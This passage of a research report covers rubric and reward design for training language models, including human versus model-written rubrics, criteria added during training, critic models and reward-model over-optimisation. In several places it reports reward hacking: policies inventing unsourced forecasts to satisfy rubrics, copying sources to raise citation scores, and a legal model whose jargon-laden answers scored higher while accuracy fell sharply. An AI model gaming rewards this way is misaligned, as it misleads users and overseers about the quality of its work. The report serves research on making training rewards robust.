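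After training on about 900 of the prompts, the small model Qwen3-4B met 73.4% of the criteria on the remaining prompts, up from 57.9%. A Qwen3 model about 60 times larger met 73.9% without this training. The small model also improved on two benchmarks that Surge didn't write, from 28.2% to 36.6% and from 41.1% to 51.2%. These gains are better evidence because the tests are independent of Surge, but they come from a single training run. Like Mercor, Surge also didn't train a comparison model on model-written rubrics.

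### What models leave out

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared human-written and model-written rubrics, though for judging answers rather than for training. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers and had people write a short rubric for each prompt without seeing the answers. A judge model then chose the better answer in each pair with no rubric, with a rubric it had written itself, or with the human one.

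| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Guessing would score 50%. These judges scored 22 to 28 percentage points higher with human rubrics than with their own, and sampling more model-written rubrics didn't close the gap.

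In one prompt, a user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric requires the answer to ask for the rate. The model's rubric misses this and checks the arithmetic, so it rewards an answer that assumes 3% and marks down one that asks. Using such a rubric as a reward would train a policy to make up figures, like the forecast in Deck B.

The gap should be discounted somewhat because Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept hard pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. Judges would probably do better on ordinary pairs. When they compared the rubrics item by item, Zhang and colleagues found that five methods of generating rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, while 54% to 76% of the generated criteria matched nothing on the human list. Foody's "half" is close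 to the highest recovery rate. But most human lists had only four to six items, so a sensible generated criterion could still match none of them.

*RubricRAG* (2026) finds that showing a model a few human-written rubrics makes the rubrics it writes only modestly more like human ones, and that choosing examples from similar questions works better.

### The same prompts with different rubrics

Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI made the most direct comparison for training. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same prompts, using rubrics written either by people or by OpenAI's o3-mini. The human rubrics did better on seven of nine measures. Some differences were sizeable, as on the general-purpose prompts, where the model trained with human rubrics beat the original in 62.2% of comparisons and the one trained with o3-mini's rubrics did so in 52.8%. Other differences were slight,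 and on GPQA-Diamond the model-written rubrics did better, 36.6% to 36.2%.

The o3-mini rubrics were at a disadvantage because the model wrote them from the prompt alone. In the medical experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, a model that had seen a reference answer wrote rubrics that did slightly better than human-written ones. The information available to a rubric's writer may matter as much as whether the writer is human.

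Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, built an automatic system around this idea. Several of them work at the carmaker Li Auto, which isn't in the business of selling rubrics, though they naturally want their method to succeed. The system has three stages:

1. A model writes criteria while looking at a reference answer and a set of principles for good rubrics.
2. Several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, do this separately, and a model merges their lists.
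3. A model studies two excellent answers and adds criteria for whatever makes them exceptional.

The resulting dataset has about 110,000 prompts with rubrics, which average more than 30 criteria each in writing and medicine. Qwen3-14B scored 60.9 on HealthBench when trained with rubrics that GPT-5.1 wrote unaided. The three stages raised this to 63.8, 65.0 and 66.2. Training the model to imitate selected GPT-5.1 answers before training it with rubrics raised the score to 69.3, above the 67.2 reported for GPT-5.

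That is a strong result for rubrics that required no expert time, but Li and colleagues didn't test them against human-written ones. They also trained without penalties, because including them lowered the HealthBench score to 63.2, which they attribute to the judge's poor accuracy with negative criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues also used RubricHub and found a decline in overall quality that HealthBench may not detect.

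*RubricHub* also doesn't contradict Foody, because GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro wrote rubrics for a much weaker model, and he made an exception for distillation. His claim is about the strongest models, which have no stronger model to write for them. *RubricBench* gives that claim some support, since it found that even Gemini 3 Pro does far better with a human rubric.

### What a task costs

Most people who discussed prices with Barber and Denain put a task at $200 to $2,000, with $20,000 possible but rare. Foody gave a range of $50 to $10,000 and the example of a task that takes an expert ten hours at $150 an hour, which costs Mercor $1,500 before its margin. Two founders told Barber and Denain that exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as shared ones.

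At $2,000 each, the 1,800 tasks in Mercor's run would cost $3.6 million, seven times the run's computing cost. A collection as large as RubricHub would cost $22 million even at $200 a task. These prices cover the whole task, including any files and software, so generating just the rubric would save only part of the money.

Cheap tasks can also waste more money than they save. Barber and Denain cite an estimate from Mechanize, a company that builds training tasks, that training uses about $2,400 of computing per task, which would be wasted on a bad task. Mercor's run used only about $280 per task, so the argument depends heavily on the size of the run.

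Paying an expert to write a rubric doesn't guarantee that the expert will write it themselves. One researcher told Barber and Denain that it was hard to make sure contractors weren't "just using LLMs".

### Why long lists make full marks rare

Experts and automatic systems both tend to produce long lists, and these become very strict if an output has to meet every item. If a model meets each of *n* criteria with probability *p*, and the criteria are independent, then

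chance of meeting all the criteria = pⁿ

If criteria are independent and a model meets each one 95% of the time, it meets all of 10 criteria 60% of the time, all of 20 criteria 36%, and all of 40 criteria 13%. On Surge's public benchmark, which averages about 21 criteria per prompt, the best model in June 2026 met every criterion on 40.4% of prompts. Assuming independence, that corresponds to about 96% per criterion, so a model can have a low score even if it meets nearly all the criteria. Real criteria aren't independent, because an answer that misunderstands the prompt will fail many at once.

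A reward given only for meeting every criterion would be useless for a weak model. A model that meets each criterion 58% of the time, roughly where Qwen3-4B began, would meet all 20 about once in 54,000 attempts. In almost every group of 16 rollouts, all 16 would score zero. Mehta and colleagues therefore reward the share of criteria met, although this lets an answer make up for a serious failure with several easy successes.

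### Adding criteria during training

Whoever writes the first list, the policy will go on to produce outputs that its author never saw. Rezaei and colleagues designed their method, OnlineRubrics, to extend the list as this happens. Each time a prompt comes up in training, the method takes these steps:

1. The current policy produces a set of answers, and a control model produces another set. The control is either the original model or the policy from the previous step.
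2. A language model called the extractor receives the prompt, the existing rubric and one answer from each set. It looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into criteria with positive weights. It repeats this for eight pairs.
3. A second instruction has the model merge duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
4. The judge scores the policy's answers on the original and new criteria together.
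5. GRPO updates the policy from those scores.

The extractor is instructed to base every criterion on something in one of the two answers and to watch for reward hacking. In the published algorithm, the list of new criteria starts empty each time, so those criteria apply to only one prompt at one stage of training.

Suppose the policy has just made Decks A, B and C about the plant closure, and the control model has made Deck E, a plainer deck in which every figure has a source. The extractor compares Decks B and E, finds that only Deck B has a forecast without a source, and writes the criterion "gives a source for every forecast". It writes "contains no unsourced figures" after comparing another pair. The merging step combines the two into one criterion with a weight of 5. The extractor also compares Decks C and E, finds that Deck C answers the board's likely objections before making its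 recommendation, and adds a criterion for that with a weight of 2.

| | Deck A | Deck B | Deck C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points from the original rubric (of 10) | 8 | 10 | 7 |
| Every figure has a source (5) | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Answers likely objections (2) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| New score (of 17) | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| New advantage | +0.39 | −1.37 | +0.98 |

Training now discourages Deck B and favours Deck C most. The rule about slide 2 remains, but the second new criterion rewards what Deck C gained by breaking it. The method can therefore reduce false rejections as well as false acceptances, even though no one foresaw either deck.

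### How much do the new criteria help?

Rezaei and colleagues compared OnlineRubrics with simpler rewards. On AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, a judge model compares the trained model's answers with another model's. The length-controlled version of AlpacaEval adjusts for judges' preference for longer answers.

| Reward used in training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | GPQA-Diamond |
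|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 34.7 |
| Human rubric | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
| Human rubric plus fixed general criteria | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 | 36.6 |
| Human rubric plus criteria drawn from single answers | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 | 33.6 |
| OnlineRubrics, compared with the original model | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 | 37.6 |
| OnlineRubrics, compared with the previous step | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 38.1 |

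The reported gain of up to 8% over static rubrics is in percentage points and comes from AlpacaEval, where the win rate rose from 46.4% to 55.0%. Extracting criteria from one answer at a time helped much less and seems to have hurt performance on GPQA-Diamond, so comparing two answers side by side probably makes the important differences easier to notice.

Adjusting for length shrinks the gain to between 2.4 and 3.5 points and removes the human rubric's apparent benefit entirely. This fits Mahmoud and colleagues' finding that rubric training makes answers longer. OnlineRubrics improves on this, perhaps because some of its criteria penalise padding, such as one that requires answers to avoid "over-specification and over-enumeration".

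The published examples are less tidy than the description of the method suggests. For a question about making a chemical from glyoxal, the human rubric already required glyoxal as the starting material, but the extractor added another criterion to the same effect. One of its other new criteria combines a plausible pathway, a justification for each step, and a distinction between established and speculative reactions. Judges often misgrade compound requirements like this. The paper also prints criteria about protecting neurons beside this question, presumably because of a mix-up in the figure.

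### Keeping the list short

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses rubrics that change during training to teach a model to search the web and write long answers with citations. The rubric writer, GPT-4.1, receives all the policy's answers to a question at once, along with the policy's search results, so it can check one answer against evidence found in another rollout.

The rubric writer adds positive criteria for useful new material and negative ones for bad behaviour. For example, a negative criterion can penalise a policy for copying its sources word for word to improve its citation score. To keep the list from growing indefinitely, the system removes any added criterion on which all the rollouts score the same, then keeps those with the highest standard deviation in scores across rollouts. Criteria written before training, based on an initial web search, stay throughout.

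This ranking favours criteria that divide the rollouts evenly. For a yes-or-no criterion, the standard deviation is 0.5 when half of 16 rollouts meet it and 0.24 when 15 do. If one deck out of 16 contains an invented forecast and half the decks lack chart titles, the criterion against invented forecasts would rank below the one about chart titles. It could then be dropped if the list is full, even though it is more important.

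The trained model averaged 65.6 across four benchmarks, compared with 53.9 before reinforcement learning and 64.9 for OpenAI's Deep Research. Only some of the 11.7-point gain is due to the changing rubrics, because reinforcement learning also rewarded searching, formatting and good citations.

### Credit for things that aren't there

A new criterion helps little if the judge gives credit whether or not the answer meets it. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) took 1,000 answers that had earned credit on a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything the criterion required, leaving the general statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. Fan and Yoon call this "vacuous credit". In one example, a criterion requires the model to ask where a patient lives, and the judge gives credit for a remark that guidelines differ by region.

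Their remedy has the judge give three scores from 0 to 1 for each criterion, and counts only the lowest:

credit = minimum of (satisfaction, coverage, support)

Coverage measures whether the required content is present, and support measures whether evidence backs it. Suppose a plant-closure deck says only that closure "would involve significant costs". A lenient judge might give it 0.8 for satisfying "states the correct closure cost" but 0.1 for coverage, because the deck contains no figure. The deck then gets the lower score, 0.1.

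Between stages of training, MetaRubric also rewords unclear criteria and gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the policy often fails. Limits on the weights keep a minor criterion from outweighing an essential one. A rewording may clarify a requirement but not change it, and the system accepts the new wording only if it improves agreement with reference judgments on separate cases. This keeps the rubric from drifting towards whatever the policy already does, but it also means that revision can't add a missing requirement.

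A different part of the reward would limit Deck B's score. The judge rates how well evidence supports the whole answer, and the answer's total score can't exceed that rating. If the forecast lowered the rating to 0.5, Deck B could score at most 0.5, however many criteria it met. This is a universal criterion with a partial gate, and it works only if the judge recognises that the forecast is unsupported.

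MetaRubric raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a test of questions about medical research, by 6.0 to 20.4 points over ordinary GRPO with a fixed judge, depending on the model. On the hardest part of HealthBench, the gain was only 2.5 to 3.2 points. Fan and Yoon also rewarded answers from which a small model could recover the relevant facts, and this reward may particularly suit a test like PubMedQA.

### Criteria that no longer teach anything

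Long lists can also contain many criteria that have no effect on training, because every rollout in a group meets them or every rollout fails them. *RuACT* (2026) measured how often this happens while training Qwen3-4B on medical questions. Across 122,768 observations of a criterion on a prompt, every rollout failed in 25.19% and every rollout passed in 35.69%, so 60.88% provided no learning signal. In the plant-closure example, all three decks state the closure cost and name three risks, so those two of the four criteria have no effect.

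Reweighting these criteria can't help, because each still adds the same amount to every rollout's reward. *RuACT* treats the two cases differently.

When every rollout fails a criterion, the method adds that criterion to the prompt. On 100 such cases, this raised the success rate from 1.13% to 91.25%, so the model could usually meet the criterion but rarely did so without seeing it. Training then nudges the ordinary policy towards the word choices it makes when it can see the criterion, but only if the answer written with the criterion in the prompt scores higher overall than all the ordinary ones.

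When every rollout passes a criterion, a model splits it into finer ones that share its weight. For example, "Names three risks", with a weight of 2, could keep a weight of 1 and give 0.5 each to "says how likely each risk is" and "says how to reduce each risk". If Deck A meets both new criteria, Deck C meets one and Deck B meets neither, their totals become 8, 6.5 and 9 out of 10, respectively. Deck B still beats Deck A, though by less, because finer criteria about risks don't cover the invented forecast.

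With Qwen3-4B, the average over four medical and scientific benchmarks rose from 56.5% under GRPO to 59.1%, and each half of the method helped separately. The gain is modest, considering that more than half of the observations had been idle. Some of those were probably idle for a good reason, since the policy may need no further training on a criterion that every rollout meets. Deleting such a criterion for lack of variation would still remove a protection, because the criterion will separate the rollouts again if the policy later starts leaving out the closure cost.

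### Differences that the extractor misses

When OnlineRubrics compares two answers, the new criteria depend on what the extractor picks out and how it interprets it. Suppose it treats Deck B's forecast as evidence of careful research and writes "includes a demand forecast" with a weight of 3 instead of the criterion about sources. If the criterion about objections remains, the decks score 0.53, 0.87 and 0.60, and Deck B's advantage is +1.39, up from +1.34 under the original rubric, so the update makes the error slightly worse.

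If both answers contain an invented forecast, the extractor can't identify that fault by comparing them. The table shows the chance that, in at least one of eight pairs for a prompt, only one of the two decks has the fault. It assumes that the previous version of the policy has the fault as often as the current one, and that the original model has it in 0.1% of decks.

| Share of current decks with the fault | Compared with the previous version | Compared with the original model |
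|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 50% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 99% | 15% | Almost 100% |

Comparing the trained policy with its previous version works well while a fault is spreading, but badly once most responses have it. The original model is then a safer control, although it can't reveal a fault that it shares with the trained policy. The two controls did about equally well in the experiments by Rezaei and colleagues. This may mean that the extractor caught most spreading faults before they became common, or that the benchmarks didn't measure the ones it missed.

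A stronger extractor would detect more, and o3-mini was much stronger than the policy it wrote criteria for. A developer training a frontier model can't count on having such an extractor, but could give the extractor more information, as Shao and colleagues do with search results. An extractor with the plant's records could search them for the forecast and fail to find it, even if it was no better than the policy at judging forecasts.

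People could also make some of the comparisons. The expert prompts used for OnlineRubrics would produce 44,736 pairs, at eight pairs per prompt in each of three passes. If each pair took an expert ten minutes at the $150 an hour that Foody mentioned, checking them all would cost about $1.1 million, and checking a random 1% would cost about $11,000. With the 1% sample, experts would probably find a fault that had spread to a tenth of the policy's outputs, but they could easily miss one that had only just begun to spread, which is when a new criterion would help most.

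## Can training work without a written list of criteria?

OnlineRubrics compares outputs to write new criteria, so it still trains the policy on a list. Other methods use no list and reward the policy if a second model can't find a fault in its work, if people would probably prefer its work to another output, or if a judge rates it highly overall.

### A critic that looks for one fault

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, train a second model, called the critic, alongside the policy. In one experiment, the policy writes short biographies:

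1. The policy writes ten biographies of the same person.
2. The critic reads each one and picks out a claim that it expects to be false. It does this four times per biography.
3. A validator, which is separate from both models, confirms that the claim really appears in the biography and checks it against Wikipedia.
4. If the claim is false, the critic gets the credit. If it is true, the policy does. Training then updates both models.

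An output is fully correct only if it meets every criterion, which is the same as meeting the one on which it does worst. The objective is therefore

max over policies, min over critics: average of R(brief, output, criterion)

where R is 1 if the output meets the criterion that the critic proposed and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect critic would find a failed criterion whenever there was one, so only faultless work would earn credit. Nobody has to list the criteria, because a single failure settles the score.

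For programming problems, the critic proposes a test instead of a claim. In one problem, the policy had to write a function to manage a drawing canvas, but its code erased the drawing whenever it resized the canvas. Before training, the critic suggested resizing an empty canvas, which can't reveal this fault. After training, it suggested resizing a filled one.

Wu and colleagues compared their method with checking every claim in every biography and with ArmoRM, an existing model that scores answers on several general qualities. The table shows their results for Qwen3-8B writing eight-sentence biographies of 50 people.

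| Training method | Correct claims | Incorrect claims | Share correct | Validator checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | – |
| ArmoRM's score | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% | – |
| Checking every claim | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 439,000 |
| Critic and validator | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 77,000 |

The critic's main advantage is needing less than a fifth of the checks. Its lead in accuracy over checking everything is small here, though it was larger in three runs with a smaller model (83.1% against 79.3%). One possible reason for the lead is that splitting a text into claims counts some of them several times. A sentence calling Aaron Kwok a renowned Hong Kong singer and actor can yield six overlapping claims, all of which affect the score. The comparison with ArmoRM is less fair because the test used the same Wikipedia checker that the other two methods had trained against.

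In programming, the critic's method raised the average score across several benchmarks from 55.1 to 56.6, compared with 55.9 for training on the existing tests. The critic's method used 2,000 problems instead of about 22,000.

### What the critic can't replace

The method depends on the validator. When Wu and colleagues replaced its verdicts with random ones, the smaller model's share of correct claims fell slightly, from 61.9% before training to 60.7% after.

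The critic also has to keep learning. With a fixed critic, 82.5% of the policy's claims were correct, slightly more than the 81.7% with a trained critic. But the policy reached that share by making fewer claims, and the number of correct claims per biography fell from 19.6 to 17.8. With the trained critic, it rose to 21.6.

For the plant closure, a critic could point to Deck B's forecast, and a validator could search the plant's records and find no source for it. If the critic objected that the evidence on slide 5 doesn't justify closing the plant, the validator would have no record to search. A judge model would have to decide, and the method would inherit the judge's mistakes.

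A good critic would at first reduce the effect of those mistakes. In the earlier example, the fallible judge checked all 60 claims in a deck, wrongly flagging 2% of sound claims and catching 80% of invented ones. Suppose it now checks only one claim per deck, chosen by the critic, and the critic picks the invented claim, if there is one, 90% of the time. The judge would then pass 98% of sound decks and 28% of decks with an invented claim, so 1 − a − b would rise from 0.24 to 0.70.

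However, the critic earns credit whenever the judge agrees with it, even if the judge is wrong. If the judge consistently misjudges particular claims, the critic can learn to pick those. About 70% of sound decks with 60 claims would contain at least one such claim, so a critic that always found one when it was there would bring the pass rate for sound decks back down to 30%.

The critic's instructions also limit which mistakes it can report. For biographies, it has to pick the sentence with "the most clearly verifiable factual error", so it can't object that something is missing. Deck D would pass under the same instructions, because its trivial facts about the plant are all true.

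### Choosing the better of two decks

People can compare two pieces of work without a written list of criteria or a validator, so unfamiliar solutions can be judged fairly. The experts in GDPval compared work this way and explained their choices. Patwardhan and colleagues found that the experts rated 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's outputs as good as or better than a human professional's work.

The drawback is that experts often disagree about which output is better. GDPval gives a comparison a score of 1 if the expert prefers the model's work, 0 if the expert prefers the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. Then

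agreement = average of (1 − the difference between two graders' scores)

Two graders picking winners by coin flip would agree 50% of the time, which makes the experts' 71% and the automated grader's 66% look less impressive.

*MKA* (2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark of professional tasks, measures agreement in the same way on single pass-or-fail criteria. Its human raters agreed with each other 99.8% of the time, and its automated grader agreed with them 96.2% of the time. The tasks differ from GDPval's, but a gap this large suggests that experts agree much more easily on whether a deck states the closure cost than on which of two decks is better.

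A list makes agreement easier partly because it leaves out questions people disagree on. Some of that disagreement reappears when people write the list. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), people independently wrote rubrics for the same business questions. The rubrics averaged 10.7 criteria, and two rubrics for the same question differed by an average of 3.6 criteria in length.

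Expert comparisons are also too slow to use directly as rewards.

### Turning choices into a score

Developers get around this by training a reward model, which learns from a fixed set of comparisons and can then score any output quickly. The usual method assumes that each output has a hidden score, r, and that

chance of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If people prefer Deck A to Deck D 90% of the time, A's score should be about 2.2 higher. If they are evenly split, the scores should be equal. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores fit people's choices as closely as possible. Whatever made people prefer one deck can influence the score, including qualities they couldn't put into words.

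This verifier can misjudge outputs that the comparisons didn't cover. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the reward model has to extrapolate if the policy produces styles, lengths or formats that were rare in the comparisons. For example, if longer answers usually won, the reward model may keep rewarding length even when more length no longer improves the answer.

A reward model can be right about nearly every comparison and still give its highest score to the worst output. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a numerical example, applied here to three kinds of deck.

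| Deck | Share before training | True quality | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Fair | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Polished, with invented figures | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

If a developer tested this reward model on random pairs of different kinds of deck, it would choose correctly 92% of the time, because few pairs would include the polished deck. In the idealised model of training, the polished deck would still overtake the good one, but its lead in score is so small that this would take until t reached about 160, compared with 18 for the bad form in the earlier example. Light training would therefore do more good than harm.

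### How much optimisation can a reward model take?

In *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained other reward models on its choices. As they optimised harder against those models, the gold score first rose and then levelled off or fell, which researchers call over-optimisation. They measured the amount of optimisation by KL divergence, a measure of how far a policy's probabilities have moved from those of the original model.

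Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the number of comparisons to this picture. They prove that

gain in quality ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality among possible outputs, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of outputs relevant to a given brief. The part of the formula containing M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M outputs and give no information about any others, which can only be expected to be average. A policy can therefore do no better than choose the best of roughly 2pM relevant outputs, and the best of a random sample improves very slowly as the sample grows.

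If every output is relevant (p = 1) and K isn't the limit, 600 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.8 standard deviations, and 300,000 allow at most 5.2. If each comparison took an expert an hour, at the $150 an hour that Foody mentioned, 300,000 would cost $45 million.

The proof assumes that knowing the quality of one output doesn't help predict the quality of another. This is too pessimistic for slide decks, since a reward model trained on one deck with unreadable text can mark down others with the same flaw. But when Aouad and colleagues trained real reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the gains grew about as slowly as the formula predicts. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well in some cases, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula.

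The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard, so they can't show how well the results match human preferences. They also selected or reweighted outputs from a fixed model instead of training a policy.

Optimising an imperfect reward can make a model much worse, not just stop it improving. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained with GRPO on legal questions, using a proxy for the true reward. The model's answers became longer, cited more sources and used more legal jargon, and their score for sounding like a lawyer rose from 0.84 to 0.98. But accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points, with 141 answers going from right to wrong and only four from wrong to right.

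*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that such a decline depends on whether the reward mistakenly gives high scores to outputs that optimisation can make more common.

Developers can collect new comparisons as the policy changes, so that the reward model is trained on the styles the policy has started to produce. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining the reward model on updated human feedback slows over-optimisation but helps less each time. It also reports over-optimisation in methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, so removing the separate reward model doesn't solve the problem.

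### Asking a judge for an overall opinion

A judge model can give an overall verdict without a list of criteria or any training on comparisons. In principle, it can notice an invented forecast, a misleading axis and a weak argument in the same slide deck, even if nobody thought to ask about them. This breadth allowed judges without a rubric to prefer the untrained model in the medical experiments.

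But a judge's preferences can also depend on things unrelated to quality. GDPval's automated grader, based on GPT-5, agreed less with experts when it assessed work by capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to earlier evidence that models often favour their own answers. Agreement was highest for weak models, whose work was easy to tell from a professional's. A judge may therefore become less reliable as the policy improves.

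The grader also lacked some fonts, so certain documents looked different during grading than they would on a user's computer. In a slide deck, a substitute font could make text overflow in the grader's copy but not in the user's.

Judges also differ greatly in how harshly they grade. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), seven models graded up to 56 student projects that teaching assistants had already graded. Four of the models show the range of harshness.

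| Judge | Average difference from the assistants' marks, out of 100 | Correlation with the assistants' marks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −6.3 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −10.2 | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −41.2 | 0.74 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −48.1 | 0.61 |

These judges used a rubric with 22 shared items, and judges without one could differ even more. For training, the second column matters more than the first, because GRPO cancels a judge's harshness if that judge grades all the rollouts equally harshly. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest to the assistants' average mark but was the worst at identifying which projects the assistants had marked higher. If Haiku graded half of a group and Opus graded the other half, the choice of judge could affect a rollout's advantage more than the rollout's quality did.

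Pairwise comparison avoids that problem, because the same judge sees both outputs. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, uses it in GDPval-AA, a version of GDPval that compares models' work with each other's. Gemini 3 Pro judged every pair at first, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2* says that a rotating panel of three models replaced it in June 2026, to reduce the influence of any one judge's quirks.

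A panel of three judges can turn one judge's consistent bias into something closer to random error, which does less harm in training, but it doesn't correct a bias that all three share. Panels also suit leaderboards better than training runs, because a leaderboard averages random errors over many tasks, while a single group of 16 rollouts gives them much less chance to cancel out. Even with 220 tasks, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* puts its top three models within 10 rating points of each other, with margins of error of at least 25.

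### Where the list goes

The instructions to a judge often contain their own short list of criteria. In *WorkFactory* (2026), the judge that compares GDPval outputs must consider correctness, completeness, usability, professional quality and faithfulness to the requested deliverables, and name the criterion that decided each comparison. Kumar and Arunachalam's reward for guessing the brief from the finished deck has no list of required content, but it still specifies four things to recover.

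Artificial Analysis combines the two approaches in AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of long business projects. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, pass-or-fail criteria cover what a judge can check in one submission, while pairwise comparisons cover the quality of the analysis and presentation. This reduces the number of criteria to write, but it leaves the hardest questions about a deck's argument to the judges' opinions.

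Lists of criteria also emerge after people or models have compared outputs. In a study by Patwardhan and colleagues, experts chose between outputs without a list and explained their choices. The researchers sorted these explanations into a list of categories, such as failures to follow instructions and formatting errors. They then wrote general instructions telling GPT-5 to check for common faults, including by looking at images of its finished files. Serious formatting errors in its PowerPoint files fell from 86% to 64%, and people preferred its work 5 percentage points more often.

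Will Brown leads applied research at Prime Intellect, which sells tools for training models. In his talk *Reinforcement Learning without Verifiable Rewards* (Brown, 2026), he recommends a similar process for judge models. He argues that mistakes are easier to see after an attempt, so developers can have several models search finished work for mistakes and then extract rubric questions from what they find. Checking those questions takes less work than repeating the search.

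A list written this way can include faults that nobody foresaw, unlike one written before training. But if the criteria stay inside a critic or a reward model, nobody can read them, and a reviewer has to rely on corruption testing to find what they omit.
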